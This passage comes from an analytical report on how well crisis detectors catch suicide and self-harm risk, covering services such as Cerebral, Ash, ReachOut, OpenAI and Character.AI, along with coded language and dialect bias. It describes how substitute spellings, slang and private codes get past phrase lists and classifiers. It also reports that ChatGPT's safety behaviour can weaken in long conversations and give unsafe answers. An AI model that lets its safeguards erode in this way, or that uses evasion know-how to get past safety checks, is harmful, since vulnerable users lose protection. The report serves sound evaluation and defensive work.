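Cerebral's staff found all of these misses. Company policy required them to pass every crisis to the specialists, so when a support worker came across one that the detector had not flagged, a specialist added it to a spreadsheet. The researchers counted every other unflagged message as harmless.

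Swaminathan and colleagues expected this method to be reliable, and it is better than many services could manage, because people at Cerebral still read the messages the detector did not flag. But nobody checked a random sample of those messages. If staff reported only half of the missed crises, the system's true recall was 94% by the smaller count and 86% by the larger. Staff may also have noticed the more obvious crises.

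Besides "tired of being alive", the list lacked phrases such as "ER", "not exist" and "not feeling okay". Adding "not feeling okay" would also let through messages about colds and side effects. The team reviewed missed crises but not false alarms, so it could identify phrases to add but not phrases to remove. A list maintained this way tends to grow, which leaves the second stage more messages to sort.

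Daily recall ranged from 89% to 100%, and daily precision from 48% to 85%. With about 18 crises a day, two misses are enough to lower recall to 89%, so low recall on one day doesn't necessarily mean that anything had changed. The team also checked patients aged 18 to 21 separately, partly because their slang might confuse the detector. The detector appears to have missed one of about 40 crises in this group, which is too small a sample to show whether slang was a problem.

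### Settings that do not match the results

In its first test, on older messages, Cerebral's classifier caught 99% of crises but wrongly flagged 88% of harmless messages. In live use, it wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless messages that passed the filter. This difference is puzzling for anyone who wants to copy the system.

Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to how they chose the older messages. To get enough examples of crises, they added messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis. Even the harmless messages from such a week can sound alarming. In one, a patient wrote, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything".

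This explains only part of the gap. Of the 820 harmless messages the team labelled, 241 came from those difficult weeks. The other 579 came from a random sample of messages that had passed the filter, so they should have resembled live traffic. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 3% of the random sample and every message from the difficult weeks, the overall rate would have been about 32%, far below 88%.

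The published scores are also inconsistent with the number of false alarms. The paper gives a threshold of 0.01 and a median score of 0.019 for harmless messages in the live month. At that threshold, the classifier would have flagged more than half of the harmless messages it scored. That would have produced over 4,600 false alarms, but specialists saw about 270.

The live system may have used a higher threshold than the 0.01 the paper reports. This would not affect the precision figure, which comes from the specialists' own button presses. But another company that installed the same model with a threshold of 0.01 might receive many times more false alarms than Cerebral did.

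### Minutes instead of hours

Cerebral introduced the system to get help to patients faster. Before then, response times to chat messages averaged more than nine hours. In October 2022, the daily median time between a patient's message and a specialist's assessment ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Specialists typically took a minute or less once a message appeared, so almost all of the remaining wait came from the software, which ran only every ten minutes.

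The comparison somewhat favours the new system. A few messages left overnight can raise an average a lot but barely affect a median. The later figure also leaves out crises that the detector missed, which weren't found until someone read the messages in the usual way. But these differences probably can't explain most of a fall from hours to minutes.

A service that already answers quickly has less to gain from a classifier. Swaminathan and colleagues cite Crisis Text Line, where a classifier cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. The quarter who waited longest saw a larger drop, from at least 35 minutes to at least 11. The Cerebral study did not measure whether faster contact prevented suicide attempts or hospital stays.

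### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

The makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, searched for misses much more actively. The chatbot can recommend a crisis line in its reply, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner. The classifier is a cascade of two learned models. An embedding model picks out possible cases, and a slower language model confirms or rejects them.

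Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December | Total |
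|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as classifier misses | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The judge flagged fewer conversations in December partly because the threshold was higher. In September, one positive assessment out of four was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, which gave them more work than they could handle. In December, a conversation needed at least three positive assessments.

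If all 456 conversations the classifier caught were genuine, it found 85% of the 536 genuine cases. But clinicians never read those 456. They read the 344 that only the judge had flagged and rejected 264, so the judge's agreement is weak evidence that a case was genuine.

A second check suggests that many of the 456 were not genuine cases. The 600 randomly chosen conversations mentioned earlier came from these 20,000. Clinicians who could not see the software's decisions found only six genuine cases among them. If all 536 cases had been genuine, the sample would be expected to contain about 16, and the chance of finding six or fewer would be less than 1%.

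At a rate of six in 600, the 20,000 conversations would include about 200 genuine cases. The classifier missed 80, so its recall would be about 60%. This estimate is rough, because such a small sample is also compatible with about 430 cases, which would put recall at 81%. Recall was probably below 85%, but how far below is uncertain. The classifier's precision is unknown, because the audit counted only those of its flags that the judge also raised.

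The judge's instructions also excluded some users whom another service might want to find. For example, hopelessness on its own did not count, and passive thoughts of death usually did not count if the user denied any intention to act and was engaging with therapy. Missing these users would not have lowered a classifier's score.

Cerebral and Ash measured recall differently, so these results don't show that Cerebral's phrase list and word weights work better than Ash's more modern classifier. Cerebral counted individual messages and relied on staff to report misses, while the Ash team counted whole conversations and had a model search every conversation in its sample for misses. A company that searches more thoroughly will find more misses and report a lower recall, even if its detector is just as good.

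### When the classifier misses and the chatbot doesn't

Ash's chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. In another example from the study, the chatbot recognized a user's private symbols for self-harm when the classifier did not.

The three failures all involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In the first, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In the second, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact another person but did not mention a crisis line. In the third, the user felt less urge to self-harm after the conversation and had received crisis resources a week earlier.

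Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians had rejected 264 of those 800, and the classifier had already flagged 456 of the rest. The chatbot's three failures were all among the 80 genuine cases that the classifier had not flagged, a failure rate of 3.8%.

The researchers also estimate, from the random sample, that both safeguards miss a risk in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. Because only about 1% of conversations contain a risk, a rate of 0.5% could mean that half of the people at risk received no crisis resources. The chatbot handled all six genuine cases in the random sample correctly, but six cases are barely enough to rule out such a high failure rate. The 77 successes in 80 harder cases make it unlikely.

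Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth reports research funding from the company. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. But the researchers published enough intermediate figures for readers to calculate a lower recall than the headline suggests.

### A queue for forum moderators

ReachOut, an Australian mental-health service, runs a forum for people aged 14 to 25. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes a learned classifier that sorts each new post into one of four levels of urgency. Moderators can leave green posts to the community. Amber posts need a moderator if nobody else replies, red posts need a prompt reply, and crisis posts suggest that someone is in danger. Every unanswered post above green appears on a to-do list beside the forum.

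The team preferred a learned classifier to written rules because it could learn from moderators' corrections. They trained it on 947 posts and tested it on another 280. Its F1 was 0.84 for separating green posts from the rest and 0.60 for separating red and crisis posts from green and amber ones. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.60 would mean that the classifier rated four in ten red and crisis posts too low. Those it rated amber would still appear on the list, but those it rated green would not.

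The next table compares moderators' replies in three periods: the four years before launch, nearly four months after an informal launch in August 2016, and almost a year after staff received training.

| Classifier's label | Median wait before | Median wait after training | Answered before | Answered after informal launch | Answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 29 min | 81% | 81% | 82% |
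| Red | 2 h 10 min | 26 min | 76% | 65% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 30 min | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 38 min | 33 min | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Moderators answered about the same share of crisis posts as before but answered them much sooner. After the informal launch, the median wait had already fallen to 47 minutes. New volunteers joined around the time of the training, so they probably account for some of the later improvement.

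All of these figures use the classifier's own labels, including those for posts from before launch, which the researchers ran through the classifier later. A real crisis that the classifier rated green therefore counts as green throughout the table, and nobody counted how often this happened.

Milne and colleagues warn that moderators who trust the list may stop looking for urgent posts elsewhere. The worry seems reasonable, because the share of green posts that moderators answered fell from 34% to 22% after the informal launch. It rose to 44% after the training, but between the launch and the training, a person in crisis whose post the classifier rated green may have been less likely to hear from a moderator than before the system existed.

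ReachOut took two precautions against missed posts. The developers adjusted the classifier to favour recall over precision, and forum members could add posts to the moderators' list. Member reports are useful even with a very good classifier, since a member may notice something in a friend's post that no software would catch.

### Counting only what the detector flagged

Some services publish results only for people whom their detector flagged. NeuroFlow, a US health software company, searches patients' journal entries for terms from a lexicon of suicidal thoughts. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action*, the company studied 425 flagged users and found that 58% of them might otherwise have gone unnoticed. About 19% had not completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that asks about suicidal thoughts, and about 39% had completed it but reported none.

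NeuroFlow chose all 425 people because the lexicon had flagged them, so the study cannot be used to calculate the lexicon's recall. The Bluesky posts collected by keyword have the same flaw.

The 58% is also hard to interpret without the lexicon's precision, which the article does not give. For example, a patient might write that a bad week "made me want to die of shame" and then truthfully report no suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire. If the lexicon flags the entry, the study counts this false alarm as a case the questionnaire missed. Clinicians read the flagged entries to improve the detector, and how many of those users they judged to be at risk would be much more informative than the 58%.

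Talkspace, an online therapy company, uses a learned classifier to alert therapists to worrying messages from their clients. Fierce Healthcare reports that the classifier flagged 32,000 people between its introduction in 2019 and late 2023. The article also calls it nearly 83% accurate and says this means 17% of flags were wrong, which describes precision rather than accuracy. If 83% is the precision in live use, about 5,400 of the 32,000 people were not at risk, but a figure from a research test may not apply to everyday messages.

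In an internal survey, 83% of Talkspace's providers found the alerts useful. Therapists are well placed to spot false alarms because they know the client and can read the whole exchange. They are also likely to notice some misses, since they read their clients' messages anyway. Talkspace could learn a lot about recall by asking therapists to report misses, as Cerebral did.

### Alerts that go to friends and schools

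Flags can do more harm when they reach people outside a health service. In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that searched the tweets of everyone a user followed. When a tweet contained a listed phrase such as "help me" or "hate myself", the app emailed the user and suggested ways to offer support. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this and did not know who was receiving alerts about them.

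Critics pointed out that a bully or an abusive former partner could use the app to learn when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended it after nine days. A better detector would not have solved this problem, and higher recall could have made it worse, because a stalker would have learned more from correct alerts than from false ones. The charity's list was easy to read, but that gave the people being monitored no control.

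School monitoring software also sends alerts to people with power over the student who wrote the text. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the monitoring company Gaggle had sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

A precision of just over a third is much better than that of Cerebral's phrase filter and would be excellent for a service that only displays a helpline banner. But a pupil whose essay sets off an alert may have to explain it to a school official, and other pupils may become more careful about what they write. As in the NeuroFlow study, the alerts don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

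### What chatbot companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their detectors in some detail but without recall figures. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's detectors perform on real conversations, apart from some moderation scores in court filings.

In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to get useful recall. In the same post, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

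Such estimates depend on the system that produces them. If b is the true base rate, R is the detector's recall and f is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then:

share flagged = R × b + f × (1 − b)

If 0.05% of messages contain suicidal thoughts, a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages would flag 0.095% of all messages, nearly twice the true rate. A detector with 50% recall and no false alarms would flag only 0.025%. A company that knows its detector's recall and false-alarm rate can correct for these errors, but OpenAI publishes neither number and does not say whether it makes the correction. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

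Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two, very many people are affected. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to 900 million weekly users and estimates that about 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or more than 190,000 a day. If one reviewer could assess 100 conversations a day, OpenAI would need over 1,900 reviewers on duty every day, even with no false alarms.

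A small team reviews cases for OpenAI's trusted-contact alerts, so the threshold for human review must be much higher than the one behind the 0.15% estimate. Most people with signs of suicidal planning therefore probably get help only from ChatGPT's replies and the crisis lines it suggests. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts it has sent or how often they were right.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. It did not say how often this had happened. It also said that ChatGPT's safety training can weaken in long conversations. For example, the model might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

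### Scores for replies

The percentages that companies do publish usually describe the chatbot's replies. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the danger became clear only gradually. Its post doesn't include the starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

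Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its models from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. The test did not involve the classifier that triggers Claude's crisis banner, so 98.6% is not that classifier's recall. Anthropic says in its protocol that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but the protocol gives no results.

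Recognizing a crisis and suggesting help may not be enough to prevent a death. NPR describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts over several months. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal. A detector that flagged those conversations would have counted as a success by the measures in this section.

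Rottenberg died in February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI introduced alerts to trusted contacts. Those alerts might help in similar cases, but only if the user has already chosen a contact, the contact has accepted, and both the software and the reviewers judge the danger serious. Each condition lowers the share of people in crisis whom an alert can help, so the detector's recall is only an upper limit on that share.

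### Character.AI's changing approach

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, seems to have begun with something close to a phrase list. Futurism reported that in 2024, after a lawsuit over the death of a teenage user, the company described a pop-up that appeared when users typed "certain phrases". Later that year, in a post quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company promised a pop-up when it detects "language referencing suicide or self-harm". The later wording could describe either a phrase list or a learned classifier.

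This kind of detection is especially hard on a service built for fiction, because a character can threaten suicide while the user is fine, and a user in real distress can speak through a character. In its descriptions, the company doesn't explain how it tells these cases apart.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). The ban protects teenagers whose distress a crisis detector would miss, but only if the service knows their age. The company introduced age checks to enforce the ban, and a teenager who gets past them still depends on the crisis detector.

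## Coded language and evasion

A writer whose wording gets past a detector may not be hiding anything, though people often call it evasion. Slang keeps changing, and somebody who uses a new expression may not know that a detector exists. Communities also adopt substitute words because a platform restricts the usual ones or because they carry stigma. Sometimes one person does word a message to avoid being flagged.

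*Stronger Together* (2025) uses "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", for wording that people adopt to evade automated moderation, such as "seggs" for "sex". Algospeak is hard to separate from slang, because a substitute that catches on becomes ordinary vocabulary for people who have never had a post removed.

| | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Language model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
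| New slang | Misses it until somebody adds it | Misses it unless the surrounding words give it away | May miss it if it spread after the model's training ended |
| A community's substitute words | Misses new words and most altered spellings | May catch spellings that resemble ones in its training data | Recognises many established ones |
| One person's deliberate avoidance | Misses any wording outside the list | Can miss wording unlike its training examples | Can miss a message that contains no clue to its meaning |

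A phrase list can include slang and substitute words because many people share them, but its owner can't predict the wording that one person will invent. Learned guard models also lose recall when people manipulate the input.

### Slang that adults do not follow

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions that children used on gaming, social media and video platforms. They tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what the expressions meant and how people could use them to do harm.

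The children recognised 92% of the harmful uses, the moderators 38% and the parents 35%. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, recognised 32% to 42%. They scored higher on basic meaning, at 58% to 68%, so they often identified what an expression meant but not how children used it to hurt each other.

The comparison favours the children, because the researchers scored the models against interpretations that children had validated. The models are also old and were tested on each expression without a surrounding message, and most of the harm was harassment rather than suicide risk. But one acronym in the set had changed from a wellness slogan into a suggestion of self-harm. On acronyms whose meaning had shifted like this, moderators were right 28% of the time and the models 32%, so an adult reviewer may not recognise slang that a detector misses.

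### What happened when Instagram restricted hashtags

The best-known study of substitute words is about eating disorders. In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags popular in pro-eating-disorder communities, whose members treat illnesses such as anorexia as a reasonable way to live. Users could still post some of these hashtags, but searches for them returned nothing. Others stayed searchable, with a warning and links to help.

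*Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study how these communities reacted to moderation. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned terms. But the 17 moderated terms gave rise to hundreds of near-identical spellings, with an average of 40 per term and 107 for one term.

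A list of the 17 original terms would have covered fewer than 3% of the variant spellings. Its matches would also have fallen steeply while the communities stayed active, so a service can't assume that a decline in flags means its users are safer.

Posts with the new spellings received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original spellings. The researchers suggest that the many related spellings led people who searched for one term to much more content. In posts with the new spellings, people also talked about self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than was usual among people with eating disorders.

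The claim in Georgia Tech's headline that banning words "makes it worse" is harder to establish. The most committed members may have been the first to adopt new spellings, and they may have received more likes whatever spelling they used. Instagram also grew quickly in those years, which could have raised engagement with later posts.

A follow-up study of more than two million posts, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that spelling variation in the community became more frequent over time. Adding the new spellings to a keyword list once would therefore not have been enough.

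Instagram users had a strong reason to adapt because the restriction cut them off from an audience. Someone talking privately to a chatbot has no such audience, and they have less reason to change their wording to avoid a helpline banner than to avoid an alert to their parents. Chancellor's team suggested making restricted terms searchable again and showing anyone who selects one links to organisations that offer help.

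### Substitute words for suicide

*Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* (Haime and Biddle, 2025) found similar gaps on Instagram, TikTok, Tumblr and Tellmi, a small British support app for young people. Plain searches for suicide and self-harm returned no posts on the three large platforms, only offers of support. Haime and Biddle then searched for coded terms for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, drawing on advice from a young people's group. Every platform returned results for at least one term, and on the three large platforms these searches led to more graphic and harmful posts and to further coded hashtags.

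On Tellmi, where people moderate everything, the results for coded terms were harmless, but nobody could post from 11 pm to 8.30 am, when the moderators were offline. Haime and Biddle looked at what a user would see and did not count posts, so their findings show that the gap exists but not how large it is.

Explicit suicide and self-harm hashtags on TikTok are often banned or altered, so Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues had to develop a new way to find relevant hashtags (*A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content*). *Digital mental health and hidden support* found that self-injury communities on TikTok also use symbolic images, which a text-only detector would miss.

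People also avoid words for reasons other than moderation. *Words Left Unspoken* studied people supporting someone after a suicide attempt and links stigma to some participants' decision to avoid the word "suicide" completely or replace it with others. The title of *When "Self-Harm" Means "Suicide"* (2025), a study of 575,261 posts by adolescents on a peer-support platform, suggests that the substitute may even be a standard term. A lexicon sorted into categories could detect such a message but assign it to the wrong risk category.

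Coded language can also cause problems for the people who use it. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which examines advice on reducing the harms of drug use, warns that it can make a message unclear or hard for its intended readers to find.

### How well language models read coded posts

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested three language models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained people had marked 44.8% of the posts as containing coded language on any subject, not just suicide. The researchers tried a plain prompt with four examples, then added guides to how people conceal meaning. They also trained a word-count model and tested it on posts collected with keywords absent from its training data.

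The paper reports accuracy and the average of two rates: recall R on coded posts and specificity S on ordinary ones. Together these fix both rates:

accuracy = 0.448R + 0.552S

average = (R + S) / 2

The table shows the results, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The guide is the researchers' own, which worked best.

| Detector | Recall, plain prompt | Ordinary posts wrongly flagged | Recall, with guide | Ordinary posts wrongly flagged |
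|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 64% | 28% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 7% | 77% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67% | 10% | 73% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 9% | 80% | 14% |

The language models missed 28% to 40% of the coded posts when given a plain prompt. The word-count model's recall was similar, but it wrongly flagged about three times as many ordinary posts. Newer models would probably do better. The researchers used a list of known terms to find some of the posts, so the set may contain more established codes and fewer new ones than ordinary traffic.

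Firoozfar and colleagues point out that how people conceal a meaning doesn't reveal why they conceal it. A post that uses a substitute word for suicide may be a joke, a news report or an offer of support, so a detector that treated every coded post as dangerous would raise many false alarms.

Nelson and colleagues report that 8.6% of the 900 simulated crises in Verily's test, or about 77 messages, contained slang or masked language. The filter missed nine crises in total, so it caught at least 88% of these messages. But the language models that wrote them were unlikely to use slang that emerged after their training. Nelson and colleagues say test data needs regular updates to keep up with slang and coded language.

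### A private code in a conversation with Ash

In the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues describe a user with a personal code that no list or training set could have contained. The user discussed the code with the chatbot: shapes and symbols stood for things related to self-harm, and colours stood for levels of risk. Later the user mentioned only the shapes, symbols and colours. The separate safety classifier did not flag these messages because none of them referred openly to self-harm or suicide. The chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

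This user had explained the code to the chatbot, so they may not have been trying to evade anything. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. Its language-model stage might have interpreted the code correctly if the explanation had been in its input. But the embedding model that runs before that stage probably filtered the messages out, because shapes and colours would not have resembled any of the crises in its training data.

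A detector that classifies each message separately, with fixed settings, gives identical messages the same label regardless of what came before them. Suppose one user has told a chatbot that "rainy" means wanting to die, and another user is discussing the weather. If both write "it's rainy again today", the detector will mislabel one of the two messages, however many examples it was trained on, because the meaning depends on the earlier conversation.

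A detector could read the whole conversation, but that takes more computing, and the user may have explained the code in a conversation weeks earlier. As a partial safeguard, Ash monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns after its classifier confirms a risk. If the user returned to the code after that, only the ordinary checks would apply.

### Publishing a list

Anyone who has a phrase list can check a message against it before sending and reword the message if it matches. If the detector is secret, people have to guess what triggers it and can learn only from visible reactions such as a banner. Publishing a word-count model's weights has the same drawback as publishing a phrase list. Publishing a language model's policy reveals less, because readers learn which subjects it covers but can't work out how the model will classify a particular sentence.

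Keeping a keyword list secret helps prevent evasion only while the list's effects are hard to see. Instagram users could check whether a hashtag was banned by searching for it, so their reaction shows that people can adapt to restrictions, but not how much more they would adapt if a company published its list.

Publication probably matters least where people want someone to notice them, as on a crisis line, and more where they fear the consequences of a flag, as on a school account.

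*Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) prints a 50-phrase suicide lexicon in full. Most of its entries are plain statements that anyone could guess, so publishing them reveals little. A list of substitute words is more sensitive because people who don't know the words can learn them from it. For this reason, Haime and Biddle left their coded search terms out of their paper and offer the list to researchers on request.

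### Keeping a detector up to date

Once somebody notices a new expression, the work needed to cover it depends on the kind of detector.

| | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Language model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to change | One entry | The training examples and then the parameters | A sentence in the policy |
| Earliest it can take effect | The same day | After labelling, retraining and retesting | After a check for side effects |
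| Effect on other messages | None | Any decision may change | Any decision may change |
| Record of the change | The new entry and its date | New data and new parameters | The edited text, but not its effects |

Adding an entry to a plain phrase list can only add flags. The list's owner can run the new entry over last month's messages and see which ones it would have flagged. Under the 20-to-1 penalty ratio used earlier, an entry reduces the total penalty if more than one in 21 of the flags it adds is a real crisis. If a new slang term adds 100 flags and ten are real, it removes 200 penalty points for missed crises and adds 90 for false alarms.

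A classifier needs examples of a new expression to learn it, and these can be slow to collect. If a service receives 500 crisis conversations a month and one in 50 contains the expression, it gets only ten examples a month. The current classifier may miss most of them, so staff have to find them some other way. Retraining can also change decisions about unrelated messages, so developers have to retest the whole classifier.

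Changing a policy is quick, but the effect is hard to predict. Firoozfar and colleagues added four older guides to their prompt, one at a time. Two of them lowered the accuracy of all three language models, even though these guides were meant to explain coded language. A service should therefore test the model on the same labelled messages before and after each edit.

The longest delay in updating a keyword list may come before anyone notices that phrases are missing. Cerebral learned which phrases its list lacked only because staff reported crises that the system had missed. Without such reports, a list may stay out of date for years even if its owner could correct it in a day.

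Direct evidence on how quickly detectors decay is scarce. Mehta and Giunchiglia found that parents understood only 31% of expressions less than three months old, compared with 68% of all expressions, but they tested people rather than detectors. The word-count result on unfamiliar keywords suggests that trained classifiers struggle with new vocabulary, but it does not measure how quickly new vocabulary appears. Neither study tracked one detector's recall over time.

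Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 true crises from each period. To find that many at a base rate of 0.5%, they would have to label about 40,000 messages per period.

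## Errors across dialects, languages and groups

A detector can perform well on average and still fail one group of users. The false-alarm gap is the difference between two groups in the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. The miss gap is the difference in the share of true crises that it fails to flag.

Suppose speakers of a minority dialect send 10,000 of the invented service's 100,000 messages, including 50 of its 500 crisis messages. Its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. The table splits the classifier's results by dialect.

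| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Crises flagged | 423 | 27 | 450 |
| Recall | 94% | 54% | 90% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,433 | 557 | 1,990 |
| Share of harmless messages flagged | 1.6% | 5.6% | 2% |
| Precision | 23% | 4.6% | 18% |

Minority speakers send a tenth of the crisis messages but account for 23 of the 50 misses. The overall recall of 90% doesn't show this gap because the majority group sends most of the messages.

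A higher false-alarm rate for one group often means that the detector flags some of that group's ordinary language as dangerous. Developers can delete the list entry responsible, or retrain the classifier with harmless examples that contain the same words. A higher miss rate often means that the keyword list or training data lacks the group's ways of expressing danger. Developers then need new list entries or labelled crisis messages from that group, and crisis messages are much scarcer than harmless ones.

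A separate threshold for a group can't close the gaps in both false alarms and missed harm, because it reduces one error by increasing the other. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, therefore recommend checking how any fix for false alarms in a community affects that community's protection.

### African American English and toxic language

The best-known studies of dialect bias concern hate speech and offensive language. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They used software to estimate from the wording whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them, or in English more typical of white users.

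On one collection, the classifier marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such white-aligned tweets. On the other, the corresponding rates for tweets wrongly marked as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

A company that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English, the group it was over-flagging. On the first collection, accuracy was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English, probably because workers had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the classifier usually labelled them the same way.

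Some of the bias came from the labels. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without being told the dialect, workers said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. When the instructions stated the likely dialect, this fell to 33.1%. Some of the drop may have come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, but the labels clearly depended on more than the text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links higher toxicity ratings for African American English to annotators' racist beliefs, but reports no effect of their race.

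The problem also occurred in readable models. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) used five collections of tweets to train logistic regressions on tf-idf scores, the weighted word design described earlier. They then ran the models on other tweets, from people who mostly wrote in language associated with either Black or white Americans.

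In nine of 11 comparisons, the models gave a negative label such as "hate" or "harassment" more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The largest ratio was for offensive language, a label the models gave to 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the others. One comparison showed no difference, and in one the Black-aligned tweets got the negative label less often.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in abuse. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed, but many remained. They did not examine the models' weights to see which words were responsible, although this design would have allowed it.

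They trace part of the bias to a word list. The team that built the collection behind the 46.3% figure had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Some of those terms were especially common in African American English, so the collection contained too many tweets in that dialect. A classifier can therefore inherit a list's bias through its training data, even if the finished detector doesn't use the list.

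### Identity words

Classifiers can also react to words that name groups of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The training data explains why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was:

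0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

So more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, and the network learned to treat the word itself as evidence.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They filled sentence templates with 51 identity terms and measured how far each term's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Differences in miss rates did not widen. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the false-alarm differences.

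If "gay" appears more often in the crisis messages used to train a crisis classifier than in the harmless ones, the classifier may flag ordinary messages from gay teenagers. Adding harmless messages that contain the word to the training data would help, but it would not teach the classifier to recognise crises it currently misses.

Another approach is to train a classifier to ignore signs of dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) report in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that this substantially reduced false alarms on African American English with little effect on overall performance.

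### Dialect tests of newer detectors

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found that most tools still scored people who used many African American English expressions as more toxic than other speakers, even when both groups discussed nearly the same subject.

More recent tests show that detectors differ in which error they make. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image requests, about half of them harmful, in five English dialects. The table compares NSFW-T, a small open-source transformer from 2022, with OpenAI's moderation service.

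| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless requests flagged | OpenAI: harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

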